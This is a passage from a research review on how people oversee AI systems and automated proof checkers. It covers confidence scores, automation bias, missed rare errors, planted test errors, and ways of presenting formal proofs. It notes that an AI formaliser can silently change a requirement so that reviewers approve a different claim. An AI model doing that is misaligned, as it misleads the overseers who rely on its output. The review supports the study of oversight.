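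Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They had 27 students solve visual pattern puzzles in three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

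The AI's answer made people more accurate, but its explanation only made them more confident. In a larger study with similar puzzles, showing the AI's probability for each option did not significantly improve accuracy over showing its answer alone.

Explanations did help people answer verbal logic questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Students who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. Students with explanations also caught more of the AI's mistakes, although they still missed over half. The probabilities were often very high even for wrong answers, so they were of little use for spotting mistakes.

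These results may differ because readers could check some explanations but not others. A logic question contains everything readers need to test the explanation, but readers who don't know the physics or history behind an answer can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds. If so, an explanation of a safety proof will help overseers who can compare it with the specification and the system, but it may only reassure overseers who can't make that comparison.

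### Experts who let the AI act alone

Most participants in this research are novices, but in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AIs. On some questions, an AI could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Players could "mute" an AI to stop it from answering on its own for the rest of the game.

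The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came too early. The paper's overall average, 3.4 questions too early, doesn't fit these figures, so the timing results are only a rough guide.

On other questions, teams first agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs, with confidence figures and explanations. This raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%.

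Confidence figures contributed little to this success. Teams cited them for 2.2% of their revisions, at most a few dozen decisions, and those revisions were right 52.3% of the time. They relied far more often on agreement between the two AIs or on their own knowledge. Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. An overseer could make the same mistake by treating a second AI reviewer's approval as independent evidence.

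A system can also use its confidence to decide which cases a person should see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The system passes questions to people so that they can correct the AI's mistakes, and showing them its answer first may defeat that purpose.

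### What an overseer would have to learn from

Like the people watching the dots, an executive who can't follow a proof has little to judge by except the stated confidence. But the people watching the dots saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes, roughly half of them failures, whereas an overseer may approve a few systems a year and wait years to learn whether any approval was a mistake.

Suppose a scoring tool gives ten systems 95% each, but the true chance that such a system is safe is 85%. If the systems are independent, the chance that all ten turn out safe is

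0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

If the score were accurate, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That is only three times the chance with an inflated score, so ten successes are weak evidence that the score is accurate. But they would make the overseer trust the tool more, even if it is overconfident. With a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, she would need about 25,000 outcomes to see as many failures as the people who watched the dots did, and her attention might fade long before then.

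People may never notice some failures. If a specification omits a danger that hasn't yet arisen, the approval looks like a success. In the learning model, trust stays the same when nobody observes the outcome and rises when someone wrongly records it as a success.

People without feedback take confidence figures at face value, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to people overseeing AI systems. Li and colleagues' participants did this even though they could look at the photographs and form their own view, which many overseers can't do with a proof. The participants could also correct for overconfidence after seeing many quick outcomes, but this is much less likely to carry over. Pilots in the icing study could soon see from the aircraft whether a response was working, which an overseer can't do.

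Real overseers have more time and more at stake than people paid a few dollars to judge photographs. They can also demand the underlying evidence, which seems to have helped participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment. An organisation could give its overseers practice on old cases with known outcomes, but Li and Steyvers did not test whether such learning carries over to new tasks or lasts beyond one session.

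Warning overseers that a score tends to be too high may not help, because people who received such a warning rejected more good advice. Li and colleagues recommend correcting the figures before anyone sees them. Correcting a safety score would require a record of past scores and what happened afterwards, which few developers of new AI systems will have.

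## What happens when people supervise a checker that is almost always right?

In most of the experiments on confidence scores, the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, so people saw many of its mistakes. An automated checker may give only one wrong verdict in 10,000. Human factors researchers have long studied people who supervise mostly reliable machines, especially in cockpits, airport security and breast screening. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiments with a proof checker, so applying the results to proofs is an inference.

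### Misuse, disuse and the trust behind them

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field still uses. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means using it too little. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will perform afterwards. People are then left to do whatever the machine doesn't. Reviewing AI-written proofs could easily become such a job. If an AI writes the proof and a program checks it, the person may be left to watch for errors that almost never occur.

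*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See explain such behaviour in steps. People form beliefs about a machine from experience and from what they hear. Those beliefs shape their trust, which shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Trust matters most when a machine is too complicated to understand fully, and an executive looking at a proof is in the same position.

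Besides calibration, Lee and See discuss resolution, which is how well a person's trust distinguishes good machines from bad ones. If one checker is right 99.99% of the time and another 90%, a reviewer who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. They also discuss specificity, which means trusting particular parts or functions of a machine instead of the whole. An overseer with specific trust might accept a checker's verdict on a proof without question but still want to read the specification.

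### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The classic figures on both come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others.

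In Skitka's experiment, eighty students operated a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

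| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for people without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by looking at another part of the screen. Only one participant followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

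The aid was still useful overall. With it, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed, a net gain of about five. Whether this makes the aid worth using depends on which events matter. If the only dangerous events were among the 12 where the aid failed, the higher total would be a poor guide to safety.

These participants relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated how reliable it was. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they thought its instructions were right less often than they were. People who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

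*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes Joachim Meyer's terms for two ways of following a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means doing nothing because the system has given no warning. When a proof checker wrongly reports "verified", the reviewer is likely to make an error of omission, because they see no reason to look for a problem. When it wrongly rejects a sound proof and the reviewer throws the proof away, the reviewer makes an error of commission. The error of omission is usually more dangerous, and nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

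Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought the two lines of research together by explaining both through attention. Complacency here means checking an automated system less than one should. It appears when people are doing several things at once and their other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. A reviewer may therefore do much better with one verdict to check and a free afternoon than with 50 verdicts and a deadline.

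### One wrong verdict every 200 working days

Suppose a checker errs once in 10,000 verdicts and a reviewer sees 50 verdicts a day. A wrong verdict then reaches her about every 200 working days, which is most of a working year. The gaps between errors will vary, and the chance of meeting none in the first 200 days is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of new reviewers would therefore get through most of their first year without a single error to find.

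Reviewers also seldom find an error. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each verdict, reviews 50 in a long day, and catches half of the errors. If the checker makes one error per 10,000 verdicts, she catches one per 20,000, which takes her 400 working days, or about 3,300 hours. At £60 an hour, each catch costs about £200,000. That is worth spending to stop the release of a dangerous system, but not to prevent a broken spreadsheet. But the reviewer has to make an effort for every verdict, while other people would bear most of the loss from a missed error.

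Catching half may also be optimistic, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

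Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread these over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half of the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the later session.

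One error in 10,000 is much rarer than anything in those experiments. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The paper behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The errors a reviewer must catch are at least as rare as most of the items that players usually missed. But the 27% shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because players had only moments to scan a bag for a shape, whereas a reviewer can spend ten minutes reasoning about a proof.

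### Seeing less, or needing more convincing?

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at seeing them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone can tell a target from a non-target. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before they say "target". If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

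miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 16% of errors and wrongly objects to 16% of correct verdicts. If her criterion rises to 1, she misses 50% of errors and wrongly objects to only 2% of correct verdicts. She can still tell errors from correct verdicts as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to object. Most days this makes her look like a better reviewer, because the checker is usually right and she makes fewer wrong objections.

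*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The researchers detected no difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

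The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Immediate feedback helped people in Li and Steyvers' experiment, where about half of the outcomes were failures. But when errors are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people learn to expect nothing. A dashboard that confirms every correct approval might make a reviewer worse at catching the rare error.

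Reviewers may also lose skill. One who last found a genuine error ten months ago has had little practice at tracing errors to their source. According to NASA lecture slides, people often respond poorly to a failure because they have lost track of what the system is doing, and the more a system automates, the greater the benefit when it works and the greater the trouble when it fails. A reviewer who has only seen the word "verified", and has not checked the AI's proof line by line, would have to learn the argument from scratch.

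### When people ignore a good aid

*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), points out that people often under-use automated aids as well as over-rely on them. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of under-use. Designers often forget how rare the danger is when they choose how readily an alarm goes off.

Suppose the reviewer's employer adds an alarm that flags 99% of wrong verdicts and only 1% of correct ones. In 10,000 verdicts, it will flag about 100 correct ones and the single wrong one. Over the 200 days those verdicts take, the alarm will go off about every second day and be right once. Most reviewers would understandably stop taking it seriously within a month or two.

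A graded alarm might help. Say that a "high" alarm catches 60% of wrong verdicts and falsely flags 5 correct ones in 10,000, and a "low" alarm covers the rest of what the single alarm flagged:

| Alarm | Times it goes off in 200 working days | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Single level | about 101 | 1% |
| Graded, "high" | about 6 | 11% |
| Graded, "low" | about 95 | 0.4% |

A reviewer could thoroughly investigate six high alarms a year. If she ignored the low ones, she would miss 39% of the errors, whereas a reviewer who has stopped responding to a single, ungraded alarm misses nearly all of them. These numbers are invented, and the benefit of grading depends on accurate grades. McGuirl and Sarter's icing study supports graded advice, but Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle study suggests that badly chosen grades could draw the reviewer's attention to the wrong cases.

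False alarms can do harm even when nobody believes them. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists wanted to work out why each mark was there, which took time and concentration away from searching the rest of the image. Making such a tool more sensitive usually adds false marks, so it can lead to worse decisions. A program that annotates a proof with dozens of warnings about harmless issues might have the same effect on its reader.

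### How professionals do with AI

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But in one study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than less experienced ones. Experts know enough to catch a mistake, but they may also trust the machine more because they have seen it be right thousands of times.

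There is little evidence about people who review technical work written by AI. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 students, researchers and professionals, mostly from software engineering, to try a tool that searches the research literature and drafts a review of it. Users had to approve the search strategy and select the papers before the tool would continue, and then approve the final report. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% rated their trust in AI-written summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. The average was 3.02, the lowest for any positively worded item. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more of this trust.

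The researchers suggest that a compulsory checkpoint doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. That is plausible, but the survey recorded what people said, not whether they read the summaries before approving them. Skitka's participants show that what people say and what they do can differ widely. A direct test would put known errors into AI-written code or proofs, have engineers review the work alongside a checker's verdicts, and count how many errors they catch.

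### Training, warnings and accountability

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students with the same simulator. Some learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Others learned that they must, and a third group also heard about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

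| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus teaching about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the teaching about errors made a significant difference, and even then people followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced errors of omission. When people are told to verify each instruction, the instruction itself reminds them to check, but nothing reminds them when an event goes unannounced. The "Verify" label had no effect on either kind of error. Participants flew the simulator straight after their training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of automation bias, but this experiment suggests that awareness alone won't remove most of that bias.

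A general warning about reliability doesn't seem to be enough, since everyone with the aid in both experiments knew that it could be wrong.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in airline-type cockpits and made some of them more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding doesn't show that an organisation can produce the feeling. Requiring reviewers to sign under "I have reviewed this proof" imposes accountability on them, as the experiment did with pilots.

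The same pilots tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, because those signs would have matched what the automation told them. If an investigator later asks a reviewer why she approved a system, the reviewer may sincerely describe evidence she never saw.

### A second reviewer

Skitka also had some students work in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Pairs made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which were meant to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties and would have competed for their attention.

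Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one visual search experiment in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses, but both will know that errors are rare, which makes them more likely to miss the same ones.

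### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can show them errors more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of cases in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

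Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. The researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. Students then found more Ts in the real displays, with no significant rise in false alarms, and the scattered displays worked about as well as a burst.

In a further experiment, 32 students searched for two letters while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Planting targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but they didn't look at more of the display. This explains the most important limitation of planting. In another of the experiments, when all the planted targets were of one letter, students got no better at finding the other.

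An employer could plant known kinds of error, such as a vacuous specification or an extra axiom, and reviewers would probably get better at spotting them. But reviewers might not get better at spotting the kinds nobody thought to plant, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch.

How often errors are planted also matters. Counting the planted ones, a quarter of the displays students saw in the first experiment contained a target. To match that rate, a reviewer with 50 real verdicts a day would need about 17 planted errors a day, which would add nearly three hours of work. One planted error every two days would bring the rate to 1%, and players of the baggage game did well when targets were more common than that. However, those players seemed to track how often each item appeared, so covering ten kinds of error might take ten times as many planted errors.

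Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. Managers use it mainly to train screeners and to send those with poor monthly results for more training. It also measures performance continuously, which is useful even if performance doesn't improve, because an employer otherwise has almost no way of knowing whether someone checking for rare errors is still paying attention. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

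Most of this evidence comes from students in sessions of an hour or so. Becker and colleagues found that planting targets works by making them seem more common and doesn't depend on the feedback. If so, the benefit should last about as long as the planting does. Reviewers who worked out that nearly every error was planted might also stop worrying about the real ones.

Other remedies have also failed. Showing searchers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet made no difference, and making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. Asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether there was one, did remove it, but the effect returned when they had to decide whether that item was a target. Similarly, a reviewer who is asked which assumption is weakest might find the right one and then decide that it is fine.

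### Is complacency a fault?

The word "complacency" suggests that the operator is to blame. Alberdi and colleagues argue that this often leads organisations to the wrong remedy, usually more training. In their mammography study, the software led some radiologists to miss cancers even though users reported distrusting it. This could happen without laziness or too much trust. Radiologists may have raised their standard for recalling borderline cases. Someone who would have recalled a patient to be safe might wait to see whether the computer marked the spot, and let the case go if it didn't. Or false marks may have left radiologists less attention for the search.

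Neville Moray attributes the problem mainly to the design of the tools. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon go further, arguing that people who know an aid is imperfect may sensibly depend on it to save effort for other work, particularly when they are busy.

Skitka's first experiment partly supports this view. Someone who obeyed the aid every time and did nothing else would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events, more than the 84 that people managed without it. But participants don't seem to have put the effort they saved into anything else. People with the aid did no better at the joystick task, and they didn't find the work any easier. A glance at a gauge would have exposed most of the wrong instructions, so their reliance seems partly rational and partly due to inattention.

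It is fairly clear that proof reviewers can do more good by reading specifications than by looking for a checker's own mistakes, which occur at a rate of one in 10,000. A second, independently written checker can look for those with very little effort. Nearly half of the AI-written specifications that Ma and colleagues audited were faulty, so a reviewer who read 50 of those in a day could expect to find more than 20 with errors. Errors that common don't produce a low-prevalence effect, and the reading would keep the reviewer in practice.

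## Which ways of presenting a proof help people understand its limits?

Reviewers of specifications need something more helpful than a formula or a badge. People in the capture-the-flag experiment judged rules no more accurately in near-English than in symbols, so rewording the formula isn't enough. Designers have therefore tried other approaches, such as showing readers a case that breaks the rule, translating each formal step back into ordinary language, or making readers think before they see a verdict. Most of these designs have been tested only in small studies, and none of the studies below tested whether an overseer understands what a successful safety proof leaves out.

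### Explaining a failed check with a counterexample

A model checker's counterexample is often a long list of variables and values. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, studied how automotive engineers at Bosch cope with such output. They surveyed 41 engineers about tasks that included checking that the requirements for a system's parts add up to the requirement for the whole. Of the 30 who had an opinion on how hard this is, 24 found it hard. One safety engineer wrote of temporal logic formulas that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

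Thirteen of the 41 then took a before-and-after test. They first used the model checker's raw output to look for a conflict between requirements in an airbag system. The output was a formula several lines long, followed by a list of states in which variables switched between true and false. They then watched a video about a tool that explains counterexamples, and used its output to find a conflict in a power steering system. That system had two channels, one of which should be in charge. The tool restated the conflicting requirements in near-English, named the components they belonged to and highlighted the state where the error occurred. It also showed that a channel was passive when it should have been in charge.

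| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Explained the conflict correctly | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Thought they had understood the output | 6 | 12 |

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The engineers also knew that the people running the test had built the tool. But the second system was harder than the first, and the researchers had made the raw output easier to read by highlighting the conflicting requirements. Since both screens marked those requirements, the second row of the table is a better test of understanding than the first. If nobody did worse the second time, the gain of seven people in the second row is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.02), while the gain of five in the first row is borderline (p = 0.06).

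All 13 engineers agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the problem, but four had identified only some of the conflicting requirements, and four had not found a correct fix. A clear explanation can therefore make people overconfident, even when it helps them. Only four engineers expected to use the tool in their own projects, mostly because it didn't fit their existing software.

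The Bosch tool explains checks that fail, whereas an overseer usually receives a proof that succeeded and so has no counterexample to look at. A tool can still produce one by dropping an assumption and searching again. In the toy adviser, a client with a loss tolerance of 3 who invests for h years gets a percentage of shares equal to

s = 5 + 6 + 0.2 · h

The allocation to shares exceeds the 20% limit once h, the number of years until retirement, is above 45. The proof assumes that h is at most 40, which leaves a margin of five years, and the first whole number for which the claim fails is 46. A 20-year-old saving for retirement at 66 would enter 46 and get 20.2% shares. This case could be called a near miss, because it lies just outside what the proof covers.

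Someone still has to choose which near miss to show. A client who mistakenly enters a tolerance of 4 instead of 3 and invests for 30 years gets 23% shares. That is further over the limit than the 46-year example, and such mistakes may be more common than 46-year investments. A solver can find the smallest change that breaks a claim, but it can't determine which change is likely in practice.

Besides these tools, Ammann's thesis for ARIA's programme calls for a monitor that checks whether what happens in use still fits the model behind the proof. Such a monitor would raise an alert the first time someone entered 46 into the toy adviser. Both are goals for teams to work towards and have no test results.

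### Translating each formal step back into ordinary language

*LeanSide* describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary mathematical English and have Lean check them. Language models split the proof into small steps, turn each step into a Lean statement and try to prove it. Another model translates each Lean statement back into English, and the translation appears beside the student's version. This last model is given the Lean code but not the student's words, so it can't hide a mistranslation by repeating them.

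The researchers watched students on a linear algebra course use the system for up to 90 minutes each. The results cover 23 students, the total used in the paper's figures for subject, year group and earlier use of the system. The paper mentions 27 sessions but explains the loss of only two, which would leave 25.

Students who doubted their proof became more confident as they confirmed that each translated step matched what they meant. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was only surprised to see the proof marked as correct, but became more confident after going through the steps and reading a warning that filled in the details of the step they had doubted. This evidence comes from interviews and observation without a comparison group, so it can't show how much of the confidence came from checking the translations.

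The confidence was mostly justified. Experts who reviewed the sessions found only one case in which the system accepted a wrong step that it had translated faithfully. Translation was less reliable. The system changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, it quietly corrected a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean statement would not have compiled otherwise. An AI that formalises a safety requirement could correct a mistake in the same way, and reviewers would then approve a proof of a different requirement from the one written.

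Students recognised about 83% of the mistranslations, and in 11 revisions the mismatch helped them find a mistake of their own. However, the researchers asked them about every translation, and people would probably notice fewer mistranslations without being asked. Students paid most attention to steps with error messages and sometimes overlooked a mistranslation because the step had turned green.

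The system also let students open the Lean code. Twenty of the 23 were glad it was there but learned nothing they needed from it, and one of them said it increased their trust. The other three found the comments in the code useful. One of these three discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0, which a green mark would have hidden. Vacuous specifications fail in much the same way. For most readers, though, access to the formal proof seems likely to add reassurance but not understanding.

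The students had written the proofs themselves, so they knew what each step was supposed to mean. An executive reading another company's specification doesn't know the intended meaning, so they can't compare the back-translation with it. Back-translation should therefore help most when the person who wanted the requirement checks it. For the toy adviser, that would be the investment expert who decided what cautious clients need.

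### Restating a proof and questioning it

A restatement can also be formal. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Jason Hickey describes having AI agents restate each specification in simpler vocabulary. Lean then checks that the original statement implies the restatement. If S is what the agents proved and S′ is the simpler version, the check is

S ⇒ S′

A restatement may therefore leave something out, but it can't go beyond what was proved. For the toy adviser, Lean would accept "a client with a tolerance of 3 and a horizon of 40 years gets at most 20% shares", which is one case of the original. It would not accept "every client with a tolerance of at most 3 gets at most 20% shares", because that drops the limit on the horizon and is false for a client who enters a horizon of 60 years. This safeguard is valuable because summaries often lose their conditions, but it applies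 only to formal statements. Someone could still add the false claim when turning the restatement into English for a website.

The most familiar kind of restatement begins as a software test. An engineer writes down what the program should do for one client, and an agent turns that into a small theorem. This suits domain experts, who can often judge one case more easily than a general rule. A list of correct cases can still leave out the one that matters, so it should include some near misses.

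Hickey also questions the proof by asking the agents to unfold a definition, justify an assumption or try a variant. They support their answers with statements that Lean has checked. An investment expert could ask what "risk-averse" means and learn that it is a tolerance of at most 3. She could ask why the proof needs the 40-year limit and be shown the client with a 46-year horizon. If she asked whether the limit on shares could be 15%, she would learn that the claim then fails for a client with a tolerance of 3 and a 21-year horizon, who gets 15.2% in shares.

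Restatements look like a promising way to learn a proof's limits, but the evidence is one specialist's account of his own project. Hickey had built proof systems for 15 years before he used the method, and he doesn't claim that it would work for others. He reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's records. That shows that the checker works, but not whether restatements help people understand what it checked.

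A study that Carreira summarises suggests that how much a language model helps people depends a lot on how they question it. Fourteen master's students used one while learning to verify programs in Dafny. It helped substantially, but students who gave it plenty of context and reasoned about its answers did best, while those who deferred to it did worse. This may be partly because stronger students asked better questions. Even so, an executive who types "is it safe?" would probably learn much less from such a system than an expert who asks about a particular client.

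### Making people think before they see the verdict

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they see or accept an AI system's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose which ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If reviewers can choose how a proof is presented to them, they may well choose the design that reduces over-reliance least.

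Later results are less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, tested three ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models. One withheld the final answer so that people had to work it out. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model. *LeanSide* cites this work as evidence that people may become more confident after accepting wrong advice.

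The closest test that used formal specifications is the second MIT experiment, in which drawing paths took people extra time but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Committing to an answer first may reduce over-reliance, but it can't give people knowledge they lack.

When people are asked to check a translation also matters. LeanSide required students to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" beside every translated step before they could submit their work, but students usually left this until all the verdicts were green. Its designers considered asking for confirmation before showing any verdict, but did not test this because they worried that it would be tedious and that students would have to wait for a new translation after every "not what I meant".

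A screen could ask readers about a safety proof's limits before showing the result. It might ask the investment expert, for example, to describe the client she would worry about most. If she entered a tolerance of 3 and a horizon of 60 years, the screen would show that the proof doesn't cover this client and that the program would recommend 23% shares. She would then have tested the proof's limits with a case from her own experience. Nobody appears to have tried this. At two minutes per question, a reviewer with 50 verdicts a day would spend an extra 100 minutes, so it makes more sense for new or changed specifications than for routine results.

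### Stating what the verification doesn't cover

An easier remedy is to add a sentence about what lies outside the proof. Carreira plans to test this in an online experiment with four conditions, from no explanation of formal verification to a detailed description of what it does and doesn't establish. Participants will consider a password manager, a messaging service, an AI financial assistant and a service for sharing health data. The experiment will measure whether they understand the guarantee, whether they would use the product and whether they think the guarantee covers more than it does. The proposal dates from April 2026, and no results appear to have come out since.

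A table showing who could see a person's data looked promising for explaining differential privacy, but extra technical detail about secure hardware may have backfired. In her review of research on security communication, Carreira found that people want to know about risks, but too much detail about threats can make them anxious. She found no studies of formal verification, and most of the research took place in single sessions, so it can't show whether people remember a warning a month later.

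A statement of scope can include a number. Hickey reports how much of his project's computer chip design was checked, rather than loosely calling it "verified". The version submitted in August 2026 had 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and 288 of them (32%) came from designs checked in Lean. AI agents wrote the code for the other 614. He gives no percentage for a revised version with 1,468 flip-flops because nobody has repeated the measurement, whereas a "verified" badge would probably have stayed the same.

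Keeping such statements up to date is one aim of Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*. He starts from the fact that nobody fully understands a large AI system and asks what would make partial understanding acceptable. He sets six conditions:

- its scope and assumptions are explicit
- people can inspect the evidence without relying on the system that produced the claim
- someone is responsible for each claim and decision
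- the remaining unknowns are visible
- the relevant people can act on the information
- someone keeps it up to date as the system changes

Dykstra also proposes a register of what nobody has tested or explained. Each unknown should have an owner and lead to an action, such as another test or a limit on use. An entry may also expire, since an organisation might accept a gap during an emergency but not for years afterwards. For the toy adviser, one entry could be "we don't know whether clients understand the question about losses", with the name of the person who will find out.

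Auditors could test the register by making a change and timing how long the displayed status takes to update. If they alter the web form on Monday and the screen still displays "verified" on Thursday, the delay is at least three days. Dykstra calls this delay invalidation latency. He describes his proposal as "a framework, not a completed method", and it includes no experiment on whether people make better decisions with a register. Its main strength is that it treats a missing update as a failure, whereas most studies of explanations assume the explanation is still true.

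### Rebuilding "Verified safe, 99.9%"

Suppose the toy adviser comes with a screen that reads "Verified safe, 99.9%". The overseer asks where each part comes from. "Verified" refers to the proof about shares. The 99.9% turns out to have nothing to do with the proof. The developer took 2,000 sample portfolios, and human reviewers judged 1,998 of them suitable. "Safe" has no evidence of its own, so it should go. The rest could become this:

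| Part of the screen | What it displays |
|---|---|
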